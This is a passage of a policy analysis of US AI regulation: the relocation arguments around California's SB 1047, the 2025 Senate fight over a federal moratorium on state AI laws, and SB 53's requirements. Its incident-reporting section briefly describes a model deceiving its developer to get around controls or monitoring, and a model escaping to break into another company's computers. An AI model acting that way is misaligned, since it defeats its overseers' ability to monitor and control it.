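Other members of Congress were less specific about relocation. Fortune (2024) reported that eight of them urged Newsom to veto the bill because of the obligations it would place on companies that make and use AI. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". After the August amendments, members of Congress wrote to the speaker of the California Assembly, acknowledging the improvements but still finding substantial problems with the bill's basic design (House Science Committee Democrats,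 2024).

OpenAI (2024) sent its letter, signed by chief strategy officer Jason Kwon, on August 21. Kwon wrote that SB 1047 would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state" for better opportunities elsewhere, and he endorsed Lofgren's warning about incorporation and withheld models. He described OpenAI as a San Francisco company but never wrote that OpenAI itself would move. He was predicting what other people would do, which is weaker than threatening to relocate.

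Most of Kwon's letter argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because of the national security risks and to avoid a patchwork of state laws. This fits awkwardly with the argument that people would leave California, because a company that could escape the state's rule by moving to Texas would have less need for Congress to act.

The closest thing to a threat from OpenAI came from an anonymous source. The Bloomberg story in NDTV, citing one person familiar with the company's real estate plans, reported that OpenAI had put conversations about expanding its San Francisco offices on hold amid uncertainty about regulation in California. Pausing talks about new space is a much smaller step than closing existing offices, and the pause did not last long. By September 23, while the bill was still awaiting Newsom's decision, OpenAI had finalized a lease on another whole building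 in the city, according to CoStar News' *OpenAI ramps up San Francisco expansion with latest full-building lease* (2024).

In *The California Approach*, the conservative Texas Public Policy Foundation promised that states like Texas would welcome companies driven out of California.

### The CalChamber-backed study

CalChamber, which led the business coalition against the bill, backed an economic analysis that seemed to give the warnings stronger support. The analysis, Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), is a short slide deck dated August 12. It concludes that "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries would shut down or leave the state.

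Most of the deck is about how much California had to lose. It cites a Forbes list of the 50 most promising private AI companies, 32 of them Californian, and an estimate that Bay Area AI startups received $27.4 billion in investment in 2023, more than half the world total. For jobs, Encina used a federal industry category with 111,259 employees in California, who earned $24.0 billion and paid about $1.86 billion in state income tax. The category includes OpenAI and Anthropic, but it covers research and development across the physical, engineering and life sciences, except nanotechnology and biotechnology, so it would also include a laboratory that tests new alloys.

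California's share of the industry also varied widely with the measure. Encina quotes one source in which Bay Area companies accounted for 59% of American AI job postings, and another in which the whole of California had about 15%. The deck also describes a rise in the state's capital gains tax revenue from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion over ten years as "a 32% increase", but the increase is 132%. The chamber repeated the wrong figure when it publicized the study in CalChamber Alert's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes*.

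Even if all these numbers were correct, they would not show that companies were going to leave. Encina's argument that they would leave rests on one slide about legal uncertainty. For startups, it cites Midha's interview, in which he asked whether researchers' salaries, data and earlier training runs would count toward the $100 million threshold. The final text counted only computing costs, which excluded salaries and data. For established companies, Encina cited research showing that users could trick models into ignoring their safeguards, so a developer might be unable to affirm that its model posed no unreasonable risk. That is a fair concern about compliance, but it applies equally in every state.

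Encina admitted that the potential loss was hard to quantify, and it did not estimate how many companies would move or compare the cost of complying with the cost of moving. It suggested that other American states would attract companies because they already had clusters of AI companies and moving there was cheaper than moving abroad. It did not address whether a company that moved to another state would still have to obey the bill.

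### What a company would have gained by moving

Wiener (2024) had answered this question six weeks before the study appeared, in a July 1 open letter titled *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He said it was false that the bill would cover only developers located in California. He compared it to the state's data privacy law, which applies to companies that do business in California wherever they are headquartered. He argued that a developer could not avoid the bill by relocating unless it was willing to give up the world's fifth-largest economy. In August he told reporters that OpenAI's argument about talent leaving "makes no sense", and Fortune quoted him calling the fear of an exodus a "tired argument".

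He was right about the type of rule, but the opponents had combined several predictions, and his reply answers some better than others.

A company would have achieved almost nothing by moving its headquarters or changing its state of incorporation, since neither affected whether it counted as a developer under SB 1047. OpenAI and Anthropic had incorporated in Delaware for unrelated reasons years before Lofgren warned about companies incorporating outside California.

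Kwon predicted that engineers would leave California, but one who left a frontier developer in San Francisco for one in Seattle would still have been working under SB 1047. The bill's main provisions about employees protected them from retaliation, which gave them little reason to leave. For large numbers of engineers to go, the bill would have had to shrink the industry or make some other state more attractive in a way that Kwon did not explain.

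The prediction that new companies would start elsewhere has a similar problem. Very few startups can spend $100 million on computing for one model, and Wiener noted in July that no publicly released model had yet reached 10²⁶ operations. Midha objected that more and more models would cross such a threshold as computing got cheaper. That is a good objection to a threshold based only on operations, but a much weaker one when the threshold also requires $100 million of spending, which cheaper computing makes harder to reach. If a startup did grow large enough, the bill would have covered it even in Miami once it had customers in California.

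Withholding models from Californians is more plausible, because it could at least have weakened the state's claim to regulate a company based elsewhere. Meta's decision in Europe showed that a large developer will sometimes do this. But Meta's head office and most of its researchers were in the United States, whereas a San Francisco company that blocked Californian customers would still have been training models, or at least directing the training, from inside the state. To avoid the bill, it would probably have had to both leave California and stop selling there.

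Wiener overstated the history when he wrote that, whenever California regulates, people say companies will flee and "It never works out that way". Citibank's move to South Dakota shows that companies do sometimes leave other states when they can escape a rule by moving. California's car rules are a better precedent for his bill.

### The case against the bill if nobody moved

Even if no developer could gain by moving, the bill might still have hurt California. A rule that applies equally to every developer does the most economic damage where developers are most concentrated. If the bill made every developer hire 5% fewer researchers, San Francisco would lose far more jobs than Austin.

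Liability was the most obvious way this could happen. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), which its coalition sent to legislators in August, compared the bill to holding an engine's designer responsible for any dangerous vehicle someone else later builds around it. The comparison is exaggerated, because CalChamber wrote that the designer would be "automatically liable", whereas SB 1047 required a violation, such as a failure to take reasonable care. The bill also excluded harm from information that people could reasonably get elsewhere. But nobody could be sure what reasonable care meant for a technology this new, and Lofgren pointed out that the standards and tests a developer would need did not yet exist. A cautious company might have delayed a model, or kept it smaller, without leaving California.

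Wiener replied that developers already faced greater liability under ordinary tort law, which lets anyone harmed by a model sue and has no $100 million threshold. That is true, but SB 1047 would have kept that liability and added to it. He also wrote in July that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe followed a developer's failure to test its model or reduce the risk. The final text also allowed court orders to stop a violation and penalties for an imminent threat to public safety. The added risk was probably modest for a careful developer, though it was more than Wiener suggested.

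The problem was worse for open-weight models, which a developer publishes for anyone to download and modify. As Wiener said, the bill did not ban these models, and its shutdown duty did not apply once a model left the developer's control. But a developer had to test for what other people's modifications might do and take reasonable care to prevent the resulting dangers. That is much harder once the weights are public, because a developer cannot recall them or stop people from removing the safeguards. Lofgren expected developers to stop releasing open models. Startups everywhere would then have lost free models to build on. Some would have turned to models from foreign developers with no presence in California, against whom the attorney general could hardly have enforced the law, so there would have been leakage even if no company relocated.

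Investors and founders might also have reacted to what they believed about the bill, whether or not it was true. In a letter of August 6, the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) complained of "considerable regulatory uncertainty" and liability for misuse, and worried about models developed "outside California's jurisdiction". More than 140 founders had signed a letter claiming that companies outside the state would be exempt, so a few might well have started their next company elsewhere, and California could have lost some jobs. But a good lawyer could have quickly corrected the mistake, and the organizations warning about this effect were among those spreading the false claim.

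The strongest reason to move was that California would have had more trouble enforcing the bill against a company based elsewhere. The bill would have let the attorney general demand a developer's unredacted protocol and audit report. A company with offices and several thousand employees in San Francisco would find it hard to refuse, but one with only customers in the state might contest its jurisdiction first, then argue that California was regulating training done in another state. The pork decision would have helped California, but the rule it upheld applies only to meat sold in the state. SB 1047's duties began before training, when there was nothing to sell, so applying it to a company in Texas would have raised a harder constitutional question.

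Leaving might therefore have given a developer some delay and a better argument in court. These benefits seem unlikely to have justified the cost of moving for a company that wanted to keep its Californian customers, since a large developer could have fought the same lawsuit from San Francisco.

CalChamber also warned in its alert that the bill's identity checks could push customers away from American cloud providers. This is more plausible than a developer moving to Texas, because customers can change cloud providers without relocating, and California would have struggled to enforce the checks against a provider overseas.

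### Anthropic and Musk

Frontier developers disagreed about the bill. Before the August amendments, Anthropic had said it would support the bill if Wiener made certain changes, and he made some of them. On August 21, the date of OpenAI's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, although he was not certain.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI was also training large models, said a few days later that California should probably pass the bill. Fortune (2024) still described him as a supporter in December, when he was about to work with the incoming Trump administration. Musk was already willing to move companies out of California. In July 2024 he had said he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X to Texas, citing a California law about gender identity in schools.

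These positions are hard to reconcile with the claim that no serious developer could tolerate SB 1047. They are weaker evidence about startups, since a large company can afford lawyers and auditors, and Midha argued that big technology companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. But OpenAI opposed the bill even though it could also afford lawyers.

### Newsom's veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's reliance on model size and cost, and did not mention relocation. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so a law that covered only the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

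Newsom's objection to the size threshold conflicted with what the startup investors wanted, because a bill that covered small but dangerous models would have reached more startups. He also rejected the main argument of OpenAI's letter. He disagreed with people who thought California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

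Economic worries may still have influenced Newsom. He had heard the warnings, since OpenAI sent him a copy of its letter and eight members of Congress had asked him for a veto. Near the start of his message he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, the same figures that Encina had taken from Forbes. But he credited this lead to the state's universities, workforce and intellectual freedom, and did not suggest that any of the 32 was about to leave. The closest he came was a warning about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", which concerns a loss of innovation rather than its move to another state. On the public evidence, the threat of relocation was at most a minor factor in his decision.

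CalChamber (2024) welcomed the veto, saying the bill would have put California's place as the global hub of innovation "at tremendous risk". In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for the oversight of massive corporations. Newsom convened a group of experts to advise on what California should do next.

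Because Newsom vetoed SB 1047, no company had to choose between obeying it, leaving California and withdrawing its models. Neither the bill's opponents nor Wiener could therefore cite evidence of how companies had responded to the law. A developer that expanded in San Francisco in 2025 might have done so even if the bill had become law, or only because the veto had removed the reason to leave.

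## The attempt at a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, May to July 2025

Less than eight months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Republicans in Congress tried to bar every state from enforcing its AI laws for ten years. They put the moratorium into President Trump's main tax and spending bill, which the House passed on May 22, 2025. Senators then changed how long the moratorium would last, which states it would bind and which laws it would exempt, before voting 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it.

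| Version | Length | States bound | Main laws spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, May 22 | 10 years | All | Laws with criminal penalties; general laws that treat AI like comparable systems |
| First Senate text, June 5 | 10 years | All, on a plain reading | General laws |
| Senate rewrite, late June | 10 years | States that took new broadband money | General laws |
| Blackburn–Cruz compromise, June 29 | 5 years | States that took new broadband money | General laws, including some on child safety, if they did not burden AI unduly |

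### The House version

The House Energy and Commerce Committee released its first text of the moratorium on May 11. Before the full House voted, the drafters added an exemption for criminal penalties and limited the moratorium to AI "entered into interstate commerce", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The second change would have made little difference, because nearly every commercial AI product crosses state lines.

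The bill as passed, on the U.S. Congress website, barred states and local governments from enforcing any existing or new law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or "automated decision systems". Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington State, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, pointed out in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that legislatures could still have passed AI laws. They would have had little reason to pass laws that nobody could enforce.

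The term "automated decision systems" covered far more than AI. It included any process derived from statistical modeling or data analytics whose score, classification or recommendation materially influenced a human decision. A bank's credit score could qualify even if a statistician had worked out the formula in the 1980s. In *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025), the law firm Goodwin predicted effects on the oversight of finance, insurance, education and healthcare.

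States could have kept laws whose main purpose was to remove legal obstacles to AI or speed up permits for it. The drafters also meant to spare general laws that treat AI like any other system doing the same job, but they joined the two conditions with "and". Read literally, the clause would have protected only laws that both promoted AI and imposed no special requirements on it, and few consumer protection laws promote AI. A court might have read the clause more generously, but a company resisting a state lawsuit could have argued for the literal reading.

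### What the ban would have done to frontier laws

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June, while the Senate was considering the ban. The bill applied to companies that had spent at least $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #57*. It would have barred them from releasing models that posed certain risks and required them to be open about their safety practices (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

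Under the House text, New York could not have enforced those duties until 2035. The text barred states from singling out AI for rules on design, performance, documentation and civil liability, among other things, and RAISE consisted almost entirely of such rules. The version of SB 53 that California later adopted would have been affected in much the same way, since a safety framework is documentation. Its whistleblower protections would have had a better chance of surviving, because they govern how a company treats its employees. In its *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation also expected both the House and Senate versions to curb frontier laws.

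Because the House ban exempted criminal penalties, a state could not have sued a developer for failing to publish a safety framework, but it could have made that failure a crime and prosecuted the developer. Wiener had dropped a much narrower criminal penalty from SB 1047 after companies objected. The ban was meant to lighten regulation, but it might have pushed states toward the kind of penalty that developers disliked most.

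Congress offered no federal safety standard to replace the state laws. People harmed by a model could probably still have sued for negligence, because negligence law applies to everyone. But no state could have required a safety plan before harm occurred, and no federal agency would have gained the power to require one. A ten-year pause would also have had to suit models that nobody could predict. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, noted in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* that ten years earlier nobody had built a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

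Companies could probably have enforced the ban themselves. *The AI Moratorium* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) reached this conclusion about the Senate's version, which used nearly the same operative words. It compared that version to the preemption clause in the 1978 Airline Deregulation Act, which courts have let airlines use to block state rules. A developer sued under RAISE could have asked a federal court to block the suit, whatever the administration thought of the law.

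### Broadband money

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Republicans held 53 seats, so they used budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority. Under the Byrd rule, senators can remove any provision from a reconciliation bill that has no effect on federal spending or revenue, or only an incidental one. A ban on state AI laws is regulation, and the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on such questions, was unlikely to advise that the House's version complied.

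Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, therefore attached the ban to the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD). Congress had given BEAD $42.45 billion to extend internet service to places without it. Roll Call (2025) reported that Cruz's June 5 text added $500 million for AI infrastructure and required states that wanted the money to pause their AI rules.

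But the wording, which TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reproduces, still ordered all states participating in BEAD not to enforce their AI laws. The Center for American Progress noted that the order applied whether or not a state wanted the new money. Losing funds was an extra penalty for disobeying. The text also dropped the House's exemption for criminal laws.

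After the parliamentarian raised concerns, Cruz rewrote the provision in late June as a "temporary pause" for states that accepted the new funds. The parliamentarian ruled on June 27 that a narrower version could stay in the bill, according to News From The States.

Senators disagreed about how much money a state would risk. Cruz maintained that the conditions applied only to the new $500 million. Cantwell argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that they applied to all $42.45 billion. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) noted that the federal government had already committed that money to the states, but Cantwell stressed that the states had not yet committed it to the companies that would build the networks. She thought the Commerce Department could freeze it or take it back.

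Bullock and Arnold read the measure somewhat more narrowly. In their view, a state could lose all its BEAD funds if it took any of the new money and then broke the ban, even by accident. Refusing the new money would be safer, though the department might withdraw the state's old grant for another reason, such as poor performance, and attach the ban when it reissued the money.

Cantwell used Utah as her example. Its BEAD allocation was $317 million, about 0.75% of the program. If the government had divided the new fund in the same proportions, Utah would have received less than $4 million. On Bullock and Arnold's reading, the state would have put its $317 million at risk to get that money.

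The budget rules had also weakened the ban as a way to stop frontier laws. Once it bound only states that took the new money, California could have declined and kept its own rules. Even a tenth of the fund would have been $50 million, a trivial amount for a state of California's size. Because frontier laws are usually market-based, one large state that declined could still have regulated every developer that sold there. Poorer and more rural states had more reason to take the money, but they were not writing frontier laws. The ban would have threatened California mainly if Cantwell was right about the older grants.

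### The case for the ban

The moratorium was the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), and the White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it. Google and OpenAI favored having Congress take AI regulation away from the states, according to a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal (2025). The venture capital firm a16z, which had campaigned against SB 1047, also backed the moratorium.

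Supporters of the moratorium most often complained about the patchwork of state laws. The Chamber of Commerce backed the moratorium for the sake of consistency (Gundani, 2025). Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, told a conference that states had proposed more than 1,000 AI bills in six months and that a patchwork of frontier rules "would also be really damaging", IAPP reported.

For frontier developers this was a prediction, because in May 2025 no state had a frontier safety law in force, and most bills never become law. The argument also supports a single national rule, which the ban would not have created. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, asked for a federal standard, which is different from a pause, when The Verge sought its views for *The war is on for Congress’ AI law ban*.

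The Center for American Progress accused the industry of helping to create the patchwork, because companies that complained about it had often opposed federal privacy bills that would have replaced many state laws. This is a fair criticism of the companies' sincerity, but compliance still costs money, and the think tank conceded that smaller firms' worries about cost might have some basis.

Supporters could also argue that AI is interstate commerce and so a matter for Congress. This argument works well for state rules on training and testing a model that a company sells nationwide. But the ban went much further. Cantwell's list of affected laws included city bans on rent-setting software in Philadelphia and Minneapolis, a Montana law on election deepfakes, and Maryland's rules on AI purchases by its own agencies. The Maryland rules do not require a developer in San Francisco to change the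 model it sells to other customers. A ban limited to state rules on model development would have fitted the argument much better.

Cruz also invoked competition with China, telling the Senate that "Communist China" hated the compromise, but he gave no evidence for this in the speech. The usual argument is that state rules slow American developers and let Chinese ones catch up. This is a claim about leakage between countries, so if it is right, it also counts against strict federal rules and gives no particular reason to take the power from the states.

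### The case against the ban

Opponents came from both parties. They included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to the law firm Covington. State legislators wrote to Congress on June 3. On June 5, California's House Democrats sent the Senate a letter opposing the ban, which they called "sweeping" (California House Democrats, 2025). Less than a year earlier, eight members of Congress had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. A politician could oppose one state's frontier AI bill and still want states to be able to pass such laws.

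Anthropic was the most prominent developer to object. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The New York Times* on June 5 that he understood the motives for the ban but found it "far too blunt an instrument", The Verge reported. He wanted Congress to set a national transparency standard and feared that the ban would block state laws with no federal policy to replace them. Frontier developers were split, as they had been over SB 1047.

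Many Republicans objected mainly on federalism grounds. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, said she had not known about the moratorium when she voted for the House bill and would have voted no if she had. Axios (2025) reported that Republican senators thought their own states had useful AI laws and disliked putting popular internet grants at risk.

The federalism argument is strong when a state is governing its own affairs. The Center for American Progress argued, for example, that blocking state rules on how judges may use AI to draft opinions would violate the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. The argument is weaker for frontier models, because both their risks and the cost of regulating them cross state lines. That is a good reason for Congress to act on frontier safety, but the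 ban did not address it.

Child safety had more political force, and the House and Senate versions differed on it more than the public argument suggested. The House version would have let states prosecute people for making AI-generated sexual images of children, because those laws carry criminal penalties. The first Senate text had no such exemption, and the Center for American Progress warned that it could block a recent Utah law that extended the definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images. Both versions endangered laws that let victims of sexual deepfakes sue for damages. These concerns did not help the case for frontier laws, however, because Congress could have exempted every state child safety law and still blocked RAISE.

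Opponents also doubted that Congress would ever write a federal standard. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, told the Senate that "this body has proven that they cannot legislate on emerging technology". Her examples were online privacy and two bills to protect people from AI copies of their work or likeness (Congressional Record, 2025). Carmakers and food companies had accepted federal rules because they feared state ones. A ten-year ban would have removed that fear for AI companies, although supporters could argue that Congress would feel more pressure to act once the states could not.

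Polling seems to have favored opponents of the moratorium. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that opposed it, published a YouGov survey in which voters were against it by about three to one. Many of those voters had probably never heard of the clause, part of a very long budget bill, so their answers would have depended heavily on how the question described it.

### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

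Tennessee has a large music industry, and in 2024 it passed the ELVIS Act, which protects people's voices from imitation, including by AI. Blackburn wanted to save that law and child safety laws. On June 29, she and Cruz agreed on a version that cut the ban from ten years to five.

*Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, from Senator Blackburn's office, gives the full text. The text kept the $500 million fund and listed examples of general laws that states could still enforce, including those on unfair business practices, online child safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. But the list ended with a condition that such laws address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden".

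In *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary published that night, Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded that the condition probably undid the exemption. A comma separated the condition from the examples, which suggested that it applied to all of them. They thought the ELVIS Act would fail the condition because nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. Even if a court eventually disagreed, companies could have spent years suing states over the question. More than 130 organizations made a similar objection in a statement quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*.

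The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, defended the deal in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*. It saw the new list as a clarification, since the earlier texts had already exempted general laws. That is partly right, but the compromise also added a burden test that the earlier Senate texts lacked. A company could then have argued that a data protection law burdened AI too heavily, even if the law applied equally to everyone and would have been exempt before the compromise.

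The compromise also did not protect frontier laws, because they apply only to AI and so are not general laws. A state that took the money could not have enforced them until 2030.

The revised text made clear that the conditions applied only to states that accepted some of the new $500 million. But it still let the Commerce Department withdraw "grant funds" from those states without specifying which funds, so they might have lost their older grants too.

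Axios (2025) reported that Blackburn abandoned the deal on Monday. In a statement quoted by the Center for American Progress, she worried that technology companies would keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". Until Congress passed laws such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a national privacy framework, she said, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens". She said those federal laws would themselves preempt the states. Blackburn, who brought down the ban, was therefore willing to accept preemption if federal protections came first.

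### Why the Senate voted 99 to 1

Blackburn and Cantwell's amendment to remove the whole provision came up early on July 1, during an all-night series of votes on changes to the budget bill. Cruz complained that the other side had backed out of an agreement that "would have passed easily". He then withdrew the compromise and suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, without recording individual votes, because many colleagues would prefer not to vote on it. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote anyway. The Washington Times (2025) noted that Cruz voted to remove his own proposal. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

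The House passed its bill 215 to 214, but the full House never voted separately on the ban. A Republican who opposed the ban could vote against it only by voting against the whole bill, including the president's tax cuts and immigration funding. If Greene had read the clause and voted no, the bill would have failed. Senators, however, could remove the ban and keep the rest of the bill.

By the time senators voted, they also had nothing to gain by defending the moratorium. Its sponsor had given up on it, and a vote to keep it would have put a senator on record against child safety groups and, in many cases, their own governor. Republican leaders had another reason to let it go, because Tillis and Rand Paul of Kentucky had already said they would oppose the budget bill, and the bill would fail if two more Republicans opposed it. It passed later that day on the vice president's tie-breaking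 vote.

A rough count suggests that the Senate was much more closely divided over the ban than the 98-vote margin implies. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus wanted to remove the ban, they needed four Republicans, since a tied vote would have left it in the bill. News From The States expected three Republicans to vote against the ban, Josh Hawley of Missouri, Jerry Moran of Kansas and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. With Blackburn behind the compromise, the ban might have survived on a 50 to 50 vote, but without her it would have lost by 51 to 49. The margin could have been wider, since a few more Republicans may have had private doubts. The count does not support Cruz's "easily" either.

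The Center for American Progress opposed the ban but warned its allies not to read the result as near-unanimous opposition to preemption. It blamed the defeat on poor drafting and the effort to satisfy the budget rules. That explains much of what happened, especially the fight over broadband money, but some governors and legislators did not want to lose their power over AI however well Congress drafted the ban. The vote most clearly shows that supporters could not hold a narrow Republican majority together for a ban that came with no federal protections.

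A preemption bill outside the budget process would need 60 Senate votes, including at least seven from the Democratic caucus even if every Republican supported it. Those Democrats would probably demand a federal standard in return. Supporters of the moratorium tried again that autumn through the annual defense bill, and Trump turned to an executive order in December.

States kept advancing their own AI bills. In July, Wiener expanded SB 53 to include transparency requirements for frontier developers, and RAISE was on its way to New York's governor.

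## SB 53 and its enforcement, 2025 to 2026

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 requires much less of frontier developers than SB 1047 would have, but it covers them just as broadly, wherever they are based. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its safety practices, the attorney general based the claims on older laws that apply to every business.

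### From the veto to a new bill

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The group published a draft report in March 2025 and a final one on June 17.

The final report did not endorse any bill. According to *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, it recommended a "trust, but verify" approach and warned that evidence had grown since March that models could help novices make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and that developers could lose control of their models.

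Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January as a bill to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster, and the state Senate passed it 37 to 0. In July he added duties for developers, based on the working group's report. SB 53 regulates the companies that build the models. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, pointed out that most earlier state AI bills had instead dealt with "deployers", the businesses that use AI tools on their customers.

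Opponents then won several changes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that Wiener dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. He also raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers. The committee called the result "very light-touch". The Senate approved the final version 29 to 8 on September 13, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

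### What developers must do

Most of SB 53's demands fall on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

AGORA's copy of the law lists ten topics that a large developer's safety framework has to address, including how the company uses outside evaluators, how it decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and what it would do if a model got around human oversight. The company must review the framework every year and can weaken it at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

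With each new model, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report containing basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Normally every three months, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from models they use in-house. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the ban does not cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

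The 15-day deadline for reporting "critical safety incidents" sounds demanding, but the law defines these incidents narrowly. There are four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, results in actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured
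- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and not in a test designed to provoke such behavior

So if a model escaped and broke into another company's computers, but hurt nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, the developer would probably have to report it only if the model had also deceived the developer in this way. The committee listed limiting some incident categories to actual harm as one of the concessions to opponents.

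Under the whistleblower rules, if an employee who works on these risks shows that reporting a danger or a violation contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also set up an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates on any investigation to the employee who made the report. Contractors lost these protections during the negotiations.

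Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek penalties, and only from large developers. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the law sets no fine if they do not.

### Cities and the federal government

SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. It limits the authority of cities such as San Francisco much as Congress had tried to limit California's in the summer of 2025. Unlike the proposed federal moratorium, however, SB 53 sets a replacement standard and displaces only rules on a narrow subject. Overriding local rules also makes sense because a company can escape a city ordinance that applies to local offices by moving a few miles.

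SB 53 lets California accept a federal standard in place of its own incident reporting rules, even if that standard is non-binding guidance and does not require reports to California. A developer that chooses to follow the federal standard and then fails to meet it violates California law, so the state could penalize a company for ignoring guidance that the federal government could not enforce.

This option does not extend to safety frameworks or transparency reports. If Congress set its own requirements for those, developers would have to follow both sets of rules unless the federal law preempted California's. SB 53 includes a clause saying that it does not apply where federal law preempts it, which would be true without the clause. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

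### How it differs from SB 1047

| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Main objection the change answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the main duties | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Burden on startups |
| Central duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Uncertain liability |
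| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban on release | Delays and fewer open models |
| Shutdown | Must be able to shut down copies it controls | No such duty | Technical burden |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | Cost |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Cost |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | Fear of huge penalties |
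| Cloud companies | Must check the identity of large customers | No such duty | Customers moving to foreign providers |
| Developers based elsewhere | Covered | Covered | None |

The last row matters most for the relocation argument. SB 1047 already covered companies outside California, so Wiener had no loophole to close. SB 53 has the same geographic reach, and none of the concessions on the committee's list concerns where a company is based.

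The changes indirectly weakened the relocation argument by making the law cheaper to follow, which gave companies less reason to leave or to put their next office elsewhere. Wiener's office noted that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily committed to testing their models and setting up safety protocols. The European Union also requires companies to disclose safety plans, though privately to a regulator. A large developer that sells in Europe was therefore already doing much of the work that SB 53 requires.

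Dropping the checks on cloud customers addressed a more believable warning, that customers would switch to foreign providers. The most important change, though, concerned liability. SB 1047 would have let a court judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough, whereas SB 53 mostly requires a developer to do what it has said it will do. Wiener's office stressed that the law creates no new liability for harm caused by AI. The change met the objection that Lofgren and CalChamber had pressed hardest, which would have been sensible even if no company could move.

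The lower maximum penalty, $1 million per violation, is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the threshold. No sensible company would leave California to avoid a fine that small, but it may also be too small to deter violations. A developer that expected to earn $50 million from releasing a model a month early might decide that the fine was worth paying, unless the state could prove many violations or the bad publicity drove away customers.

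### Which duties a company could escape by leaving

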